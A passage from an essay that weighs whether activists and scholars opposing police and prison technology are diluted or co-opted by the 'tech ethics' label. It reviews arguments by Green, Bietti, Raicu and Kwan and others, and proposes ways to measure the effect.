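The dispute is partly about how critics of technology describe themselves. When some readers objected to Ochigame's essay on "ethical AI" in December 2019, three scholars whom Green quotes defended it on Twitter. Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, called it "All the way correct and worth the time to read". Lilly Irani, who studies the politics of technology work, wrote that "AI ethics is not a movement". Ruha Benjamin wrote that "many of us do not frame our work as 'ethical AI'".

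Green concludes that many people central to exposing the harms of technology see their work as distinct from tech ethics. Benjamin's reply supports him most directly, though she speaks only for "many of us." In the remarks quoted, Noble endorses the essay but doesn't describe her own work, and Irani denies that AI ethics is a movement but doesn't name what she belongs to. None of the three says there that the label has weakened anyone.

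A different objection is that an ethical argument is still ethical when it is called something else. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, and the philosopher Jonathan Kwan, who used to work there, make this case in *When It's About Power/Justice/Human Rights, It IS about Ethics*. They respond to critics who say that technology raises questions of power, justice or rights rather than ethics. Raicu and Kwan point out that applied ethics includes the questions of who should have power and which uses of it are legitimate.

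They also argue that "justice", in its usual meaning, cannot replace "ethics" without leaving out matters such as empathy and the weighing of benefits against harms. If people stretch the word to include these, it becomes as broad as "ethics". Human rights law does not settle everything either, because rights can conflict and someone has to explain why they deserve respect.

This is a good reply to the slogan "it's not about ethics", since abolitionists plainly make moral claims when they say that police should not track or cage people. It is a weaker reply to the labelling argument, which is about "ethics" as the name of a particular set of institutions and practices. Similarly, a pacifist has a view on the ethics of war but might object to being listed as an army's ethics adviser.

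Raicu and Kwan grant that the critics are attacking a particular way of doing ethics, which is not political enough and helps some companies avoid regulation. They conclude that the process of moral debate "matters, much more than what we call it". If so, an abolitionist who joins the debate but doesn't call it ethics gives up little that Raicu and Kwan value.

The word "ethics" causes trouble partly because people in technology already use it in several senses. Green cites an analysis that found four: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. An activist who accepts a company's invitation to discuss ethics may expect to talk about justice when the company means legal risk.

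The legal scholar Elettra Bietti thinks some critics have let companies define "ethics" for everyone. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she writes that ethics is "under siege" in technology policy, partly because people now associate it with companies regulating themselves. A longer version in *Technology Ethics in Action* describes three mistakes that make up "ethics-bashing": separating ethics from law, treating it as nothing more than self-interested politics, and setting it against social justice. Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer, joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Bietti replies that law cannot replace ethics, because people already make moral judgements when they write and interpret laws.

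In Bietti's discussion of surveillance, some people object that it makes them censor themselves, some that it leads to discrimination, and others that it denies people equal respect. These differences matter to a campaign because someone mainly worried about discrimination might accept cameras with fairer rules, while someone who thinks surveillance is disrespectful might want a complete ban. A coalition against licence plate readers may not notice this disagreement for years, until a vendor offers a fix that some members want to accept.

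However, Bietti also criticizes corporate ethics on grounds that an abolitionist could accept. Bietti argues in *Technology Ethics in Action* that ethics work inside a company rarely benefits the public, because managers control its budget and limits, and that it seldom pursues moral questions for their own sake. Even sincere work can mislead if the company presents a partial remedy as a full one. Bietti's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about individual posts and may distract people from the algorithms that choose what they see.

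Green also warns critics against ceding ethics to companies, since critics need moral philosophy themselves. He warns defenders of moral philosophy that insisting on the importance of ethics may make corporate practice look respectable. His advice is therefore compatible with using moral arguments against police technology while objecting to the label "tech ethics".

Some philosophers are harder on their own profession. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) describes the history of professional philosophy as largely one of "sell-outs" who defended the rich and powerful. Harcourt's *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) argues that challenging superficial ethical labels is not enough, because criticism of AI can also hide people's own responsibility for the values AI embodies. For example, a council that blames its patrols on a biased forecast may never ask why it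 wanted so many.

The form of mainstream ethics, more than the word "ethics", may make it easy to co-opt. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) blames the dominance of general principles, which companies can adopt without changing anything in particular. Van Maanen recommends starting with close study of a practice and its politics, then comparing it with similar cases. One precedent is an American commission on medical research in the 1970s. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served on it, recalled that its members could usually agree on specific cases even though they disagreed about principles.

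van Maanen asks whether such a practical and political approach still counts as ethics. Whatever its name, it would be harder for a company to absorb. PredPol could easily have endorsed fairness. It could not have endorsed a map of its investors and data feeds, drawn by people who wanted to shut it down, without drawing attention to them.

### What the label offers

Activists and scholars have practical reasons to accept the label. Green observes that opportunities to publish, win grants and influence policymakers are moving towards tech ethics, which draws in scholars who do not embrace the term. He treats this as evidence of corporatization, but a researcher on a short contract may be unable to do the work without those opportunities.

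Ethics venues also reach people who build the tools. In 2020 Barabas and three colleagues presented their argument for studying judges instead of defendants at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which technology companies help to fund. Many of the data scientists who heard it would probably not have come across it at a meeting about bail.

Staying away from tech ethics can strengthen milder groups, a drawback that the dilution argument tends to leave out. Suppose a foundation will fund five projects on AI ethics and policing. If abolitionists refuse to apply, groups that want audits will get all five grants, and officials will hear even more about audits. Those groups gain influence even though no abolitionist has softened a demand. Refusing the label protects a group's independence, but it may speed up the process that King and Busa describe.

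A group can accept the "ethics" label without the money by speaking at an ethics event and turning down the sponsor's grant. Disclosing funding would also help, and Bietti wants more of it in philosophical work on technology. But a disclosed grant can still influence which questions a researcher asks, and a local group with no other income can't always afford to turn one down.

### Three uses of the label

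Barabas's work is a good test of the claim that the word "ethics" dilutes these movements, because her best-known article on refusal has "data ethics" in its title and she describes herself in it as a member of the data ethics community. Her argument is still forceful. She writes that terms such as "fairness" have begun to "blunt our collective imagination", and that reforms framed in progressive language are among the most effective ways to co-opt a movement. In place of fixed rules she wants an "ethics of encounter", an idea from the writers Carla Bergman and Nick Montgomery, in which people work out shared values through frank and often uncomfortable conversations.

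Barabas's other work does not suggest that the label softened her aims. *Beyond Bias* discusses "ethical AI" in criminal law and ends by calling for an abolitionist understanding of the carceral state. In *Care as (Re)capture* (2023), she was still attacking prison software, arguing that officials had used Verus to make prisons seem necessary and protect them from liability for neglect. Her doctoral thesis is titled *Uninventing Carceral Technology*.

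One scholar's career cannot settle whether the "ethics" label weakens these movements, but it shows that the label does not always do so. Tech ethics could still gain undeserved credibility by including them. A lecturer could make the field look broader than it is by putting Barabas's work on a reading list next to a company's fairness toolkit. Students who read the work would find an attack on the assumptions behind the toolkit, so the effect would be strongest on people who saw only the list.

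*Performative Ethics From Within the Ivory Tower* (McFadden and Alvarez, 2024), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, looks more like an example of dilution. McFadden and Alvarez accuse their fellow computer scientists of doing well-intentioned ethics research that changes nothing. They say that courts should stop using software to predict reoffending because it perpetuates a long history of violence, and that few AI researchers call for removing harmful algorithms. They consider reforms such as better dataset documentation useful but insufficient, and warn that reform can "deradicalize radical traditions".

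The article's practical advice is much milder. McFadden and Alvarez say they intentionally offer no concrete solutions. They end with seven first steps, such as acknowledging systems of oppression and reflecting on a project's effects before starting it, and a company could add most of these to its ethics training. Only one of the seven mentions organising, and none is to decline a contract or join a campaign against a particular tool.

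The label may not be to blame for this. McFadden and Alvarez wrote a primer for computer scientists who may never have read about prisons and need somewhere to start. They also defend the lack of solutions on abolitionist grounds, quoting Ruth Wilson Gilmore's comparison of abolition to magic, something people do not yet know how to explain. Another abolitionist might have written the same ending for an activist magazine. To show that writing for an AI ethics audience caused it, someone would need an earlier draft or a comparable piece for different readers.

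The third case is an event on "Rights, access and refusal", which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, held in a series on the future of AI ethics. The institute's announcement, *Prototyping AI ethics futures*, lists talks on disability and access, including one with examples from a lesbian separatist collection of talking books. Another speaker planned to question the habit of matching every access problem with a technological solution. The announcement does not mention policing.

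It uses "refusal" loosely, to include people who opt out of data-driven technologies in everyday life, so a reader could get a milder idea of refusal than Simpson's or Benjamin's. But the lack of discussion of policing is not a sign that the idea has been weakened, because refusal did not begin as a response to policing, and disabled people have their own reasons to reject devices that others design for them.

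The example of Sarah Chander, the event's respondent, is a reason to doubt that people who speak in ethics settings always moderate their demands. She held a fellowship with JUST AI, a research network on data and AI ethics, and was also a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network that joined Fair Trials in asking the EU to ban predictive policing completely.

### What would count as evidence

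An experiment could test whether companies borrow credibility from these movements. Researchers would show people the same news story about a campaign against a police database, calling the campaign "AI ethics" for half of them and "opposition to police technology" for the rest. Everyone would then read a company's ethics statement and say how much they trusted the company and whether they wanted a law. If those who saw the ethics label trusted the company more, that would give some support to the second premise of the borrowed-credibility argument.

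Measuring whether groups weaken their demands would take longer. Suppose ten groups accept ethics grants and ten similar groups do not, and eight groups in each set initially demand complete bans. Three years later, four of the funded groups and one of the unfunded groups have dropped that demand, so the grants might account for three of the four changes among the funded groups.

The comparison could still mislead, since groups that are already moving towards compromise may be more likely to apply for funding. A funder willing to test whether its money makes groups more moderate could solve this by choosing among applicants by lottery. Researchers would also have to read the demands closely to distinguish groups that stopped asking for a ban as a compromise from those that stopped because they had won one.

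Green reports no measurement of either effect. His case rests on what happened in science, business and other movements, and on accounts by people who worked in tech ethics. The breast cancer research comes closer to the evidence needed. Strach's *Market Activism Political Advocacy and the Marketing of Health Issues* combined a survey of 1,500 Americans with a case study of activism through shopping, in which part of a product's price goes to a cause. Strach concluded that this activism creates institutions that define social issues and make them less political. A similar study of police technology would have to follow the same groups over time, because a single survey cannot show whether the label softened their demands or groups with softer demands chose the label.

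Some of the data may already exist in the timelines Johnson and colleagues built of campaigns against algorithms. Researchers could go back to the documents behind the timelines and note when campaigners or companies began to speak of ethics, and whether the demands changed afterwards. But forty campaigns would be too few to measure a small effect, especially as only some concerned the police.
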